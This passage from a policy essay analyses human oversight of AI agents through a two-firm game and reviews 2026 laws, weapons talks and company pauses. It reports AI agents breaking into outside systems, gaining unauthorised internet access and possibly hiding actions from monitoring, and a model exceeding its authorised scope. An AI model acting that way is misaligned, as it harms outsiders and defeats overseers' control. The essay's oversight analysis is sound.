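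*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to governments and armies, which might have to cut back on expensive human checks or fall behind rivals that have already done so. This could lead to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The argument shows that there is pressure to adopt agents, but Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can outweigh it and slow or stop adoption. Airlines, for example, could save a lot of money by flying with one pilot, but regulators require two on large passenger planes, so no airline gains an advantage by cutting one.

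### Two firms and a missing rule

A simple game shows what such a rule changes. Suppose two furniture makers each earn 12 before the cost of supervising their agents. Human checks cost a firm 2. Without them, its agents' mistakes cost it 3 on average. If only one firm drops the checks, it can deliver faster and takes business worth 4 from its rival. The table gives the resulting profits, with the first firm's profit first in each pair.

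| | Second firm keeps checks | Second firm drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps checks** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **First firm drops checks** | 13, 6 | 9, 9 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between people and an AI. Each firm earns 3 more by dropping the checks, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and earn 9 each instead of 10. They do this only to win or keep customers. A firm with no rival would keep the checks, because they cost 2 and prevent losses of 3.

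A law requiring the checks would work if the expected penalty for breaking it were more than 3. If inspectors caught a quarter of offenders, the fine would have to be more than 12, a firm's entire earnings before supervision costs. Requiring firms to publish a safety policy would not change the profits in the table unless customers, investors or courts reacted to the policies.

Making firms pay for the harm they do to outsiders could also work. If an unchecked agent causes outsiders average losses of 5, and a firm's rival keeps its checks, the firm earns 10 by keeping its own checks but only 8 by dropping them and being held liable. Bengio and colleagues want developers to be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. But liability is weakest against the largest dangers, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and there would be nobody to sue after an extinction.

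The firms could instead agree that each will keep the checks as long as the other does. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement earns 3 a month more than it would by keeping it, until its rival finds out. Both then drop the checks, and each earns 1 a month less than it would have under the agreement. If discovery takes one month, these losses cancel the cheat's gain after three more months. If discovery takes a year, they take three more years to cancel it, and by then the cheat may have driven its rival out of business. An agreement to limit AI therefore depends heavily on how quickly outsiders can verify that everyone is keeping it.

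The game assumes that customers reward speed. If customers disliked unchecked agents enough, firms that dropped the checks would lose business, and no rule would be needed. Hospitals and banks may care that much, but a customer who only wants a table delivered by Friday is less likely to.

### What the laws require

The main measures differ in whether they limit what a machine may do alone.

| Measure | What it does | Does it limit autonomy? |
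|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Requires developers to let people oversee and stop high-risk systems | Partly |
| California's frontier AI law | Requires safety policies and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires much the same | No |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | Reserves treatment decisions for licensed professionals | Yes, in one profession |
| White House accord | Asks six companies for internal controls and outside evaluation | No |
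| UN talks on autonomous weapons | May produce an agreement by 2028 | Undecided |

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general rule of human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. When software identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

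High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or control safety functions in products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 14 would apply to the furniture maker's agent if it sorted job applications, but normally not if it only paid suppliers. The Act also excludes military systems and most testing before a product reaches the market, so Article 14 would not have covered the OpenAI test that led to the July attack. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

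Article 14 allows a system to act by itself as long as someone can step in. It sensibly matches oversight to a system's risks and autonomy, but the experiments with coding agents suggest that overseers may not be able to provide all the oversight it requires.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its requirements were due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. The European Commission had argued for a delay largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

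California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

Neither law stops a company from giving an agent more authority. The laws may still influence companies indirectly, because California can fine a developer that breaks its own published policy. The threat of a fine makes a voluntary promise more costly to break, though it may also encourage companies to promise less.

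Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) limits AI autonomy in therapy. It bars AI systems from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, and it requires a licensed professional to review any treatment plan that an AI system drafts. Therapists can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling.

The Illinois rule is a human-centred constraint much like those Hancock wants, and it took effect as soon as the governor signed it. But the state already licensed therapists, so legislators knew whom to put in charge and who would enforce the rule. There is no equivalent profession to oversee an agent that both writes software and negotiates with suppliers.

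### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, met in Geneva to decide what to do next. According to *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News, 2026), nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

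The Convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. On 21 November, they settled for two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026.

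The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would limit autonomy itself, but none existed by the end of 2026. That October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. This broad support is a poor guide to what will happen, because the states with the most advanced weapons have the most to give up.

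CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a failed attempt by seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, to start treaty negotiations immediately. These countries could instead negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as a group of states did with the 1997 landmine ban. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make such weapons less acceptable, but its members could be at a disadvantage against rivals that hadn't accepted the same limits.

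### Companies that paused

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company weakened this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two-firm game predicts almost exactly this, since a company with a large lead can keep its checks without losing much business.

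Later that year, after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, both leading developers did stop some of their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier parts of training for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how the company paused training of its newest models for release for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

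OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after an agent gained unauthorised internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and using teams of agents to look for ways out of its test environments.

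OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes. Outsiders could find serious faults, but the public did not learn of them until three weeks after training resumed.

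According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is better evidence of restraint than an 11-day pause, because a company can often make up for lost training time, while shelving a launch gives rivals a chance to win its customers.

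### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that, he feared, a swarm like the one in July could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

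Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step. In the two-firm game, evaluators inside a company matter because they could discover a broken promise within weeks. The second step is harder for companies to take alone. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

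The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. None of them adopted the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and one page long. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team test its controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. The controls should also prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.

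If the companies do this well, it could help them notice a dangerous agent sooner. But the accord doesn't slow anyone down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so companies could pass quite different tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The signatories acknowledge that governments might later write the measures into law.

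Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would also wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it in research to make future models more capable.

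Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, describes the law Amodei wants. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days instead of 14, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He argues that voluntary rules are not enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

If a company finished a leading model every three months and used each one to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 15%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by about 67% to almost 100%. The effect would be smaller if the company made good progress with its older models during the wait.

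On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far machines may exceed human intelligence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they would require safeguards before systems passed each threshold. They also want common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to those that hurry. This is the same problem as in the two-firm game, where both firms earn more when a rule binds them both, so companies have a commercial reason to want it solved.

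### Doubts about the November delay

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can confirm when training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay, of more than a month, in its October share prospectus, and announced it again 11 days after its shares began trading. The post accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the delay hardly affected what the company was selling.

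The delay is also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. However, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, which is a real sacrifice if they would otherwise have improved its products. Anthropic can extend the delay, but it also decides when its safeguards are good enough to end it.

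The blogger thezvi has a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will pull its rivals towards safety, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. If Anthropic's standards are still far too low, as thezvi believes, speeding up the field may do more harm than Anthropic's example does good. Whether this is right depends largely on how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

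American politics may now matter more than either company's schedule. A federal task force announced in October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that calls for restrictions are growing while the balance of power in Washington is about to change. States have led so far, and Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that they can exceed. A federal law that overrode stricter state laws could leave companies with fewer obligations than before.

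### Hancock's pessimism against the record

Hancock expected companies to abandon human-centred limits when the limits threatened profits. Anthropic's change in February fits his prediction well. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well, though OpenAI may have judged that another attack on outsiders would hurt it more than a missed launch. His claim is hard to test because almost any restraint can be explained as long-term self-interest. But if companies hold back when accidents become expensive enough, governments can encourage restraint by raising the cost of accidents.

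His complaint that standards take too long has the strongest support. Europe postponed Article 14 partly because it lacked technical standards, and the weapons talks have produced only a mandate to draft a text by 2028.

He also predicted that machines would obstruct laws that put people first. Familiar human motives were enough to cause the setbacks in 2026, when governments with advanced weapons resisted a treaty and European legislators postponed their own rules. This is partly encouraging, since voters can replace legislators, but it also means that limits can fail long before any machine can defeat them.

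The Illinois law and the two-pilot rule suggest that his pessimism is too general. People impose limits on automation where they can easily picture the harm and an existing authority can enforce the rule. Frontier AI largely lacks such an authority, and nobody has experienced its worst dangers. Several leading developers now say they want compulsory rules, which suggests that companies don't resist every limit, but they have asked for rules while they can still write their own. Amodei's proposed power to block a model would be a much better test, because a company would have to obey it even when it disagreed.
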